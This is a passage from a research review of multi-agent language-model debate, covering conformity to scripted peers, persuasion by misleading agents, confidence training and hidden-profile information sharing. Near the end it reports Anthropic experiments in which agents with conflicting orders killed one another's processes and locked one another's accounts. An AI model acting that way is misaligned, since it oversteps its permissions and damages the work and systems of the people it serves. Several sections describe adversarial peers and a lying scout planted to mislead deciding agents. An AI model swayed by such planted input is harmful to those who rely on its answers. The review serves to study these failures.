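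A single agent with a higher token limit was often more efficient than a debate. Bertalanič and Fortuna told one Qwen agent to work carefully and check its answer, and gave it ten times the usual token limit. It scored 66.7% on the knowledge questions using 619 tokens on average, while the debate scored 60.7% using 17,401. But the same instructions made Ministral worse at arithmetic, so careful checking can't reliably replace debate for every model.

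### Where discussion helps

Debate is usually better than asking one agent once. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), three small-model agents debated for three rounds and beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three benchmarks where there was room to improve. They corrected more answers than they spoiled, mostly in the first exchange. But a vote among nine independent answers did as well on two of those benchmarks and 2.3 points better on the third. The two methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when the tokens agents read are also counted.

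It's less clear whether debate beats a single agent that thinks for longer. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found that it did for small models, even when the single agent could generate up to 8,192 tokens, though voting was at least as good as debate. Tran and Kiela (2026) found instead that a single agent matched or beat debate when both had the same budget for thinking. The first study counted all the tokens that the models generated and the second counted only the thinking tokens, so "equal computation" meant different things in the two studies.

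Debate has also beaten voting or self-correction in a few cases. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem at length before answering. On the knowledge questions, its initial vote scored 86%, self-correction 87% and debate 90%. On arithmetic, debate scored 72%, slightly below the initial vote's 73%. Each test had only 100 questions, so these small differences are weak evidence. A mixed team of Llama and Ministral agents gained more from debate on arithmetic, scoring 62% compared with 50% after self-correction, but on the knowledge questions it scored lower after debate than after self-correction.

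Larger models may benefit more from discussion. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, teams that had to negotiate a shared conclusion generally beat teams that voted if the models had 30 billion parameters or more. With 8-billion-parameter models, voting was better. The paper suggests that larger models are better at finding and correcting errors in one another's arguments. But size alone isn't enough to make debate the better method. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave Qwen2.5-32B the hard arithmetic problems, it scored 58.6% with debate and 63.0% with self-correction.

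The type of task doesn't reliably predict the outcome either. Mathematics was the best subject for debate in Wynn and colleagues' experiments and one of the worst in Choi and colleagues'. Team size could explain part of the difference. With five agents, a majority vote can often correct scattered arithmetic mistakes before any discussion, whereas three agents with three different answers have no majority, which leaves more for debate to fix.

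The theoretical case for discussion is strongest when the agents know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that if every agent has the same evidence, messages between them can't add information about the right answer. Messages can still help an agent use its evidence better, for example by pointing out a mistake, but so can another attempt at the problem. The proof doesn't apply to hidden profile tasks, where the agents hold different facts.

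Most of the accuracy results in this section come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters or from GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer models may be less willing to change their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had teams drawn from the GPT-5.6 family, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling discuss 50 questions about political and social issues. Instructions to be friendly or hostile had a large effect on how much agreement the agents expressed, but each agent's last answer matched its first 92–97% of the time. These were opinion questions with no right answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same models would hold on as firmly to a wrong answer after another agent had pointed out the mistake.

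## What makes an agent give way to a majority or a confident peer?

Agents D and E in the gem team had the right total and dropped it after reading that the other three had a different one. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put people in a similar position, and many experiments on language models copy his design.

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) seated seven to nine male college students in a room and asked them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one student, who spoke near the end, was a real subject. The others followed Asch's instructions, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. People working alone get fewer than 1% of these comparisons wrong. The 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter never did, and some did so almost every time.

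Subjects erred more often as the majority grew to three, from 3.6% of the time against one opponent to 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, but adding further opponents, up to fifteen, made little difference. Unanimity mattered more than size. When one other person gave the right answer, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Errors also fell to 9% when the lone dissenter chose a line further from the right length than the majority's choice, so part of the effect came from seeing anyone disagree with the majority.

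Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern. The error rate was 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications, which found an average of 25%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) objects that accounts of Asch's work usually stress how often people yielded, although about two-thirds of the answers were independent.

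Some of the people who yielded to the majority told Asch in interviews that they had decided the group was right, while others said they hadn't wanted to spoil his results. Agents can also give the majority's answer in public and a different one in private, but the experiments below mostly record only the public answer.

### Six scripted peers

*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) turns Asch's method into a benchmark called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, most of which need several steps of reasoning. A model first answers each question alone. In four other conditions it answers last, after six scripted peers who all agree. In two of these conditions the peers have no history and are either right or wrong. In the other two, the peers either answered earlier questions correctly and get the current one wrong, or answered earlier questions wrongly and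 get the current one right. The table shows how often models gave a wrong answer to questions they had answered correctly alone.

| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Peers wrong now, right before | Peers right now, wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
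| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, but the last measures something closer to the opposite, since the model moved away from the right answer its peers gave because they had been wrong before. The other two may also include changes that the peers didn't cause, because they count every new wrong answer, even those no peer gave, and the study didn't test models reconsidering alone.

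Smaller models gave way much more often. When their peers were wrong and there were no earlier rounds, Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of its right answers and Llama3.1-8B lost 35.3%. A longer history also modestly increased how often Llama3-70B adopted wrong answers from previously reliable peers, from 33.9% of the time after one earlier round to 44.4% after five.

The number of peers on each side mattered more than the number of rounds, but its effect didn't always match what Asch found. When one of the six peers dissented and gave the right answer, Qwen2-72B's error rate with previously reliable peers rose from about 30% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a single dissenter can make conformity worse. In their design, though, the dissenter had got the earlier questions wrong, which gave the model a reason to discount it, whereas Asch's truthful partner had no such record.

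### Is it easier to mislead an agent than to correct it?

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared unanimous peers with divided ones. Four open-weight models answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw six scripted peer answers without reasoning, and answered again. In the divided condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

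| Model | Right answers abandoned, peers divided | Right answers abandoned, peers all wrong | Wrong answers corrected, peers divided | Wrong answers corrected, peers all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

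Unanimity raised harmful revision by 47 percentage points over the divided condition and beneficial revision by only 19, which is the basis for the paper's title. But the divided condition favored the right answer, which already had three votes while each wrong answer had only one, so models had little reason to abandon a right answer and a good reason to correct a wrong one. The gap is smaller in the unanimous condition alone, where models gave up 62.9% of their right answers and corrected 51.5% of their wrong ones.

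In the same paper, models that started with a wrong answer switched to a unanimous wrong answer 56.8% of the time, about as often as they switched to a unanimous right one. At least on questions these models found hard, unanimous peers were about as persuasive when they were wrong as when they were right.

Qu and colleagues also tested a condition in which all six peers said they were unsure. Qwen changed 7.4% of its answers in this condition, so its 95.5% rate of harmful revision must be almost entirely due to the peers' answers. Mistral and Llama changed about 44%, so much of Mistral's apparent conformity could be a general tendency to change its answer when asked again.

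Asking the models to reason more made them less likely to change their answers, whether the change was harmful or beneficial. An instruction to think step by step cut harmful revision from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers were wrong, but the models also corrected fewer mistakes. Asking them to reflect on their answer after seeing the peers' answers cut harmful revision to 41.2%, but also cut beneficial revision from 52.7% to 33.4% when all peers were right. Weng and colleagues found that a similar prompt to double-check halved the rate at which Llama3-70B followed previously reliable peers into error, but raised Qwen2-72B's rate from 30.5% to 45.0%.

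Peers that give reasons can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent decide after reading five peers' opinions, and instructed some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Gemma3 12B, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma3 12B's accuracy was below 10%.

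Three opponents were also enough to produce nearly the full effect in Asch's experiment, but his subjects faced them without an ally. In Ko and colleagues' experiment, the other two peers were trying to answer correctly, and their support didn't prevent the collapse. The models seem to have responded mainly to which side had more votes. The deciding agent had instructions to integrate the opinions it received, which may have encouraged it to defer.

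### Titles, track records and reasons

Qu and colleagues gave some of the scripted peers job titles such as "team leader" or "research director". When the six peers were divided, giving one of them a title raised the rate of harmful revision from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered the rate of beneficial revision. When the peers were unanimous, a title had little additional effect.

In a second test, the peers with titles all backed one answer and the peers without titles all backed another. As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to their answer rose by about 30 points when that answer was right and 28 when it was wrong. Qu and colleagues attribute this to authority. But each added title also moved a vote to the titled peers' side, which grew from one vote in six to five in six, so the test can't separate respect for titles from the effect of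 numbers.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Who Convinced Whom?*, varying how they described a single peer. They called it either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, and said it had a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. They then measured the odds that a model would switch from its earlier answer to the peer's. The table shows their results converted to multipliers, so 2 means the odds doubled.

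| Model | Professor rather than member of the public | Strong record rather than poor record |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.01 | 2.40 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.21 | 6.72 |

All three models responded more to the record than to the title, and a professor with a poor record persuaded them less than a peer with no description. This is sensible, but the record was only a sentence in the prompt, and the models could not check it.

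A model is also more likely to choose an answer when the text giving it is labeled as the model's own. When Batra and colleagues swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared as the model's own earlier opinion, the odds of choosing that text's answer rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt made almost no difference.

Batra and colleagues also separated a peer's answer from its reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, seeing only the final answers of peers that disagreed multiplied the odds of adopting their answer by 1.8, and seeing only their reasoning multiplied them by 3.7. They therefore attribute 69% of the influence on Qwen to reasoning, and 60% of the influence on Gemma. But they produced the reasoning-only messages by deleting the line with the final answer. A worked solution usually makes its conclusion clear without that line, so some of the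 69% is probably due to the answer.

The reasoning that an agent writes after reading its peers may affect its decision less than it appears to. Batra and colleagues made agents answer before they had written anything. Among Qwen agents that later changed their answer in debate, 65.4% already gave the new answer in this early response, compared with 22.3% of those that changed it while reconsidering alone. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma.

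An agent's explanation is weak evidence of why it changed its answer. Weng and colleagues asked two models to explain cases in which they had apparently conformed. Llama3-70B acknowledged the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260, although both had changed their answers in the same kinds of situation.

### Long, eloquent and confident arguments

A single misleading peer had little effect on most models in Ko and colleagues' first experiment, but it lowered accuracy more when the researchers extended its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social stereotypes, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell by 3–4 points. Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy fell by about 10 points when the text contained enough information to answer the question, and hardly at all when it didn't. A longer argument can also include more reasons, so length alone may not explain the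 effect.

Misleading peers were more persuasive when they ran a more capable model. Three peers running Qwen2.5 14B reduced the deciding model's accuracy more than three running Qwen2.5 7B, whichever of the two models was deciding. When the peers stressed their credentials or presented formal, structured arguments, Qwen2.5 14B did worse on a test of academic knowledge than it did against neutral arguments. Qwen2.5 7B did no worse against these styles than against neutral arguments, and sometimes did slightly better. Ko and colleagues conclude that a model that is better at following an argument may also be easier to persuade with a bad one.

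It makes sense to listen to a confident peer if its confidence tracks its accuracy, but *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) gives reason to doubt that it does. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 policy debates among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the first speech, which the models wrote before seeing their opponent's, and 83.3% after the last. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more, so at least one side must have been overconfident.

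Average confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. Even when Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Predicting whether you will win a debate from an assigned side is different from judging whether an answer is true. But if confidence rises on both sides, a peer can't use the rise to decide who is right.

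In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested whether a confident argument for a wrong answer can persuade a judge who also hears a neutral explanation of the right one. One agent explained the right answer in a factual tone, a second argued forcefully and emotionally for a wrong one, and a third judged which was correct. The same model played all three roles, and the five models tested had 3 to 14 billion parameters. The main measure was the judge's error rate, with each decision weighted by the judge's confidence. For example, if a judge makes one wrong decision with confidence 0.9 and three right ones with confidence 0.5 each, its ordinary error rate is 25% but its weighted rate is 0.9/2.4, or 37.5%.

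The judge often chose the false claim, sometimes with high confidence. The weighted rate was lowest when both agents could use up to 90–120 words, and for some models it rose again with longer arguments, which fits Ko and colleagues' finding about length. But the agent defending the false claim always wrote confidently and emotionally, while its opponent always wrote neutrally. The experiment had no condition in which both wrote neutrally, so it can't show how many of the judge's errors were due to the confident tone.

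### Can agents learn to state and use their confidence?

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address the problem by training agents with reinforcement learning. Each agent gives a confidence score from 0 to 10 with its answer. The training rewards high scores on right answers and low scores on wrong ones, and also rewards the agent for reaching the right answer after reading its peers' answers and scores. This should teach agents to report their confidence accurately and to take account of their peers' confidence.

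The approach builds on Choi and colleagues' proof that counting answers leaves the expected belief unchanged. In the earlier example, a three-to-two vote for the right answer changed the weights from 6 and 4 to 9 and 6, so the belief stayed at 60%. If agents tend to be more confident when they are right, so that each right answer adds 1.2 and each wrong one adds 0.8, the weights become 9.6 and 5.6 and the belief rises to 63.2%. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that the two increments are swapped, the belief falls to 56.8%.

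The experiments used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks. Ordinary debate usually did worse than a majority vote. Debate with trained confidence beat the vote by an average of 1.3 points for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama, with the largest gains on two benchmarks that weren't in the training data.

Only part of this comes from confidence, because the training also rewarded right answers directly. Zhu and colleagues trained another version to choose the best answer without the confidence reward. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of answers, confidence added an average of 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. The trained Qwen agents also corrected more mistakes than untrained ones when both started from the same answers, so the training improved how they revised. It is not yet known whether the scores stay accurate on unfamiliar tasks, or in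 teams where only some members were trained this way.

### When is it reasonable to defer?

An agent that never changed its answer would gain nothing from its peers. A peer's answer is evidence if the peer is usually right about that kind of question and worked out its answer separately. To weigh that evidence by Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies the odds that its own answer is right by the probability that the peer would say what it said if the agent were right, divided by the probability that the peer would say so if the agent were wrong.

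Suppose D has calculated 595, is right on 70% of such problems, and knows that the answer is either 595 or 560. The odds that 595 is right are 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. Then a peer that is right 80% of the time answers 560. The peer would give this answer 20% of the time if 595 were right and 80% if 560 were right, so the odds fall to 2.33 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.58. The chance that 595 is right is now 37%, and D should switch. If the peer is right only 60% of the time, the odds are 2.33 × 0.4/0.6 = 1.56 and the chance is 61%, so D should keep its answer. With one peer and two possible answers, D should choose the answer of the more reliable agent.

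Several weaker peers can together outweigh D. If three independent peers are each right 60% of the time and all answer 560, the odds become 2.33 × (0.4/0.6)³ = 0.69. But if the three are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one peer.

For cases in between, suppose that the three peers all give one shared answer with probability r and otherwise answer independently. The error correlation between any two of them is then also r. The probability that all three answer 560 is 0.4r + 0.064(1 − r) if 595 is right, and 0.6r + 0.216(1 − r) if 560 is right. With r = 0.5 these are 0.232 and 0.408, and D should again keep its answer:

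| Peers who answer 560 | Chance that 595 is right | What D should do |
|---|---|---|
| One, right 80% of the time | 37% | Switch |
| One, right 60% of the time | 61% | Keep 595 |
| Three, each right 60% of the time, independent | 41% | Switch |
| Three, each right 60% of the time, correlation 0.5 | 57% | Keep 595 |
| Three, each right 60% of the time, identical | 61% | Keep 595 |

In this example, D should give way to the three peers only if their correlation is below 1/6, or about 0.17. Hossain and colleagues measured higher correlations, 0.20 among small open models and 0.56 among frontier models. The threshold would change with different accuracies. The calculation also assumes that D's errors are unrelated to those of its peers, which is unlikely if they all run the same model.

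By this test, giving way to six unanimous peers isn't necessarily a mistake. Six independent peers who are each right only 60% of the time would shift the odds by a factor of 1.5⁶, or 11.4, which outweighs the 9-to-1 odds held by an agent that was 90% sure of its answer. Qu and colleagues did not tell the models how reliable or independent the peers were. The models' high rates of harmful revision show that false agreement easily misleads them, but a good reasoner who took the six answers to be independent might have switched too.

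Agents seem to account for a peer's reliability better than for its independence. Batra and colleagues' models gave more weight to a peer with a good record, as they should. But in several of Ko and colleagues' tests, misleading peers swayed Qwen agents more when the peers ran Qwen2.5 14B than when they ran GPT-4o. Models from the same family tend to share errors, so their agreement should usually count for less.

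Agents also become less independent as they talk. Batra and colleagues followed teams of three through twelve rounds of debate on questions they initially disagreed about. By the end, the three agents were equivalent to 1.02–1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70–2.10 when they reconsidered alone. An agent that reads two matching answers late in a debate should therefore treat them as little more than one. Qu and colleagues recommend weighting peers by their measured accuracy on similar tasks instead of by title. A developer could also tell each agent which answers its peers gave before they read anyone else's, but none of these studies tested whether agents would then give less weight to copied agreement.

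## Why do teams overlook evidence that only one member holds?

In the conformity experiments, every agent had the same information. When members know different things, a lone dissenter may be right because it has seen evidence the others haven't. Psychologists study this situation with hidden profile tasks, in which the facts that all members share point to a wrong option, and members must combine the facts they hold separately to find the right one.

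Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example. Four village leaders must choose where to evacuate. They can cross a bridge to West City, take a tunnel to East Town, or go up to North Hill by a driveway or walking trails. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school with little privacy. They also know that a mudslide has blocked the trails to North Hill. Each leader has one more fact:

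| Leader | Private fact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading to the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The river and the dam together mean the bridge will flood, and the truck and the fire together mean the tunnel is impassable. That leaves only the driveway to North Hill. But leader 3 has no reason to think that a truck on its way to the tunnel matters, and if leader 4 doesn't mention the fire, East Town still looks safe.

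The leaders can solve this problem only if they talk to each other and the right facts come up. They can't solve it by voting or by each thinking longer alone.

### How often do people find the right option?

In the original experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read about all of these strengths and weaknesses. In another 38, each member read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of his strengths. Each strength appeared in at least one member's description, so the group could still have listed all eight.

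Of the groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the groups with divided information, although the researchers had warned everyone that members' information might differ. In the groups with divided information, discussion slightly reduced the share of students who preferred A. That share fell from 25% to 20% where the descriptions favoured B. It fell from 21% to 17% where half of each group read descriptions favouring B and half read descriptions favouring C, so disagreement at the start didn't help the group find A. All seven of the groups with divided information that chose A had at least two members who preferred him before the discussion.

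Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact is more likely to come up if more people know it. Suppose preferences have no effect, and each member of a group of four has a 70% chance of mentioning each fact it knows. A shared fact then comes up 1 − 0.3⁴ = 99% of the time and a private fact 70% of the time. If the group needs all four private facts, as in the evacuation, it hears them all only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time.

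In *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998), teams of three physicians diagnosed two hypothetical cases, and they also mentioned shared facts more often and earlier than private ones. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in a hidden profile task than when everyone had all the information. Stasser and Titus's groups were about four and a half times less likely.

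Better incentives don't remove the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups still chose the inferior option most of the time even when members had the same preferences and earned money for good choices. How people understand the task seems to matter more. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit did so 67% of the time, compared with 35% for groups that believed they didn't. The more successful groups also spent more of their discussion on the critical clues.

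People also have trouble using private facts even after they hear them. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave participants their own partial information and then a transcript of a discussion in which every fact came up. They still hardly ever found the right option.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues turned the method into HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks for language model agents. They wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from human studies and kept 57 of the 200 that they had GPT-4.1 generate. Each generated task had to pass two tests with GPT-4.1 agents that hadn't talked to one another. Agents with all the facts had to be right at least 80% of the time, to show that the task was solvable. Agents with only the shared facts and their own private ones had to be right at most 20% of the time, to show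 that they needed one another's facts. The selection didn't depend on how discussions turned out, so it didn't favour tasks on which discussion fails.

Across 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Google's models did best. After discussion, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 67.1% and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 98.1% with all the facts. Discussion didn't help GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower in a team than alone with all the facts, the largest gap of any model. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well it did in a team.

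Li and colleagues also gave the three tasks they wrote themselves to 96 people, who chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people and about 31% for GPT-4.1. This comparison is rough because it covers only three scenarios.

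GPT-4.1's low score is partly due to the instructions. The agents didn't know that their information differed, whereas Stasser and Titus had warned their students that it might. When Li and colleagues told the agents this, accuracy on these three tasks rose to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Asking for cooperation or step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. The standard prompt also limited each message to one or two sentences, which is enough to state a private fact, but the agent's opinion had to fit in the same space.

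Accuracy rose from 10.8% after 5 rounds of discussion to 23.3% after 15, then fell to 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions reinforce a wrong consensus, but the margins of error are wide enough that the fall could be due to chance.

Larger teams tended to gain less from discussion. Teams of three improved by 34.8 percentage points, teams of four by 25.0 and teams of seven by only 0.6, although teams of six improved more than teams of five. The effect of adding agents is hard to isolate because each team size had its own set of tasks, with only five tasks for each size above four. A larger team also has more to find if each agent brings another necessary fact. If each private fact has a 70% chance of being mentioned, as above, three such facts would all come up 34% of the time and seven only 8%.

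### Do agents fail to share facts or fail to use them?

Li and colleagues made every agent state all its facts in its first message. On a sample of 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. Unlike Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's participants, these agents could use the private facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion each round raised accuracy less, to 24.1% for GPT-4.1 and 71.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, because a summary can't include facts that nobody has mentioned.

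A milder intervention also worked well. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Then each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's to 72.7%. Since the agents shared facts and raised objections in the same step, the experiment can't show which helped more. (Simply telling one agent to dissent helped GPT-4.1 but hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash.)

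The size of these gains is uncertain because the starting scores are oddly low. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% on the full benchmark but 17.3% on these 18 tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 3.7% on them, while its results by team size imply an average of about 34% on the full benchmark. The 18 tasks may have been unusually hard, or the settings may have differed. Still, 92.6% is far above both of GPT-4.1's baselines.

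Forcing agents to state everything isn't practical when one of them has a long log or manual. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate*, Chu and Shen (2026) study what agents need to send instead. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally common, each agent will correctly put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these probabilities and need to exchange the connector types to settle the question. So the confidence scores that helped Zhu and colleagues' debating agents can be useless when the evidence is split between agents.

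Chu and Shen measure the information lost by sending only probabilities:

loss = H(Y | S, P) − H(Y | S, U)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer Y, S is the shared information, P the agents' probabilities and U their private observations. In the connector example, the loss is one bit, which is the whole answer. The loss is zero if the agents' observations are independent once the answer and the shared information are known, as with three separate sensors that each give a 70% reliable reading of the same machine.

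In tests where small Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models had to check a product against an order, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sharing the specifications gave it in all 60.

It can also help if the agent that needs information asks for it before the other agent sends anything. In another test, one agent had a table of repair decisions and another had the error code to look up. When the first agent sent as many entries as would fit in 64 tokens without knowing the code, Qwen teams answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. When the second agent sent the code first, they answered all 100 correctly. But Gemma teams left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first was then no better than sending entries blindly. Asking also requires an agent to know what it is missing, and Leader 3 in the evacuation does not know that there is a fire to ask about.

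### Do newer models share better?

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes hidden profile experiments with the company's own models. Groups of four agents discussed two options, for example in hiring or buying property, and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, at least three of the four agents chose the right option about 85% of the time with Claude Mythos 5, but only 17–36% of the time with the other models. Random voting would produce that result 31% of the time. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

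Anthropic concludes that performance rises with the model's intelligence. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that neither size nor individual accuracy reliably predicts team performance, although they compared older models from several companies. Most of the improvement in Anthropic's results comes from a single model, Mythos 5, and the company doesn't explain why it did so much better. Still, the result shows that failure on these tasks isn't inherent to teams of language models.

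Mythos 5 also did well when the missing information was another agent's instructions. In 120 episodes per model, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to kill one another's processes and lock one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked out the others. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours. Agents that made peace often did so after realising that the others simply had conflicting orders.

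Agents may not learn from one another even when they have a place to talk. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned one another.

In a larger experiment, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game, using a shared forum and code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts, which either told the agents to form teams, assigned them roles such as programming or play-testing, or put one agent in charge as chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and the games were all bad. Teams of Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 proposed many conflicting changes and then abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared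 files and got most of its changes accepted.

Sharing seems to have worked better in a search for security flaws. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same 15 open-source projects, a forum for coordinating and instructions to review one another's findings. With Mythos Preview, this team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million, about a third as many per token. But the separate agents could search only the projects' core code, where the two methods found similar numbers of flaws per token. About half of the team's finds were elsewhere. The team's agents built tools and specialised, but the experiment can't show how much this helped, because no separate agents were free to search wherever they liked. The task is also easier to share than a hidden profile, since each flaw counts even if no other agent acts on it.

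### When should a team believe one member?

Agents can solve a hidden profile only if they believe a colleague whose facts nobody else can confirm, but believing too readily is also risky, as another of Anthropic's experiments shows. An agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered, and the agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable. The agent could catch the liar by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. As the rate of lying increased, the Sonnet models' accuracy on route decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

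Anthropic argues that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one problem and worsen the other. To see why, suppose the shared facts make option A 80% likely to be right and option B 20%, and one member then reports a private fact that favours B. Assume the member would certainly report this fact if B were right, and would report it falsely, by mistake or on purpose, 5% of the time if A were right. The odds in favour of B become 0.2/(0.8 × 0.05), or 5 to 1, so the team should switch to B. If the false report rate is 40%, the odds are 0.2/(0.8 × 0.4), or 0.625 to 1, so the team should stay with A. Switching is the better choice only when the false report rate is below 25%.

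The number of members who favour A doesn't appear in this calculation, because the 80% already includes the shared facts they all rely on. An agent that counts votes will therefore give too little weight to the lone report.

But an agent doesn't have to trust every colleague equally. In the scout experiment, the liar's reports contradicted what other scouts had seen. In a hidden profile, the other members haven't seen the private fact, so their silence isn't evidence against it. An agent that noticed this difference could reject the liar's reports and still consider the private fact. Mythos 5 had the best results in both experiments, so a model can improve at one without getting worse at the other. Anthropic didn't test the harder case in which one member has a decisive private fact and another invents one. For that, the company points to human institutions such as courts and professional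 reputations, which let people rely on a single witness but discourage lying.

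## When does giving way trap the whole group in a wrong answer?

After two rounds of debate, every agent in the gem team says 560. The team can still recover if D or E would answer 595 in private and later says so. If both would now answer 560 in private too, someone has to work out the right total again. Whether a wrong consensus lasts therefore depends partly on whether the agents that gave way also changed their private answers.

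### Has an agent that gives way changed its mind?

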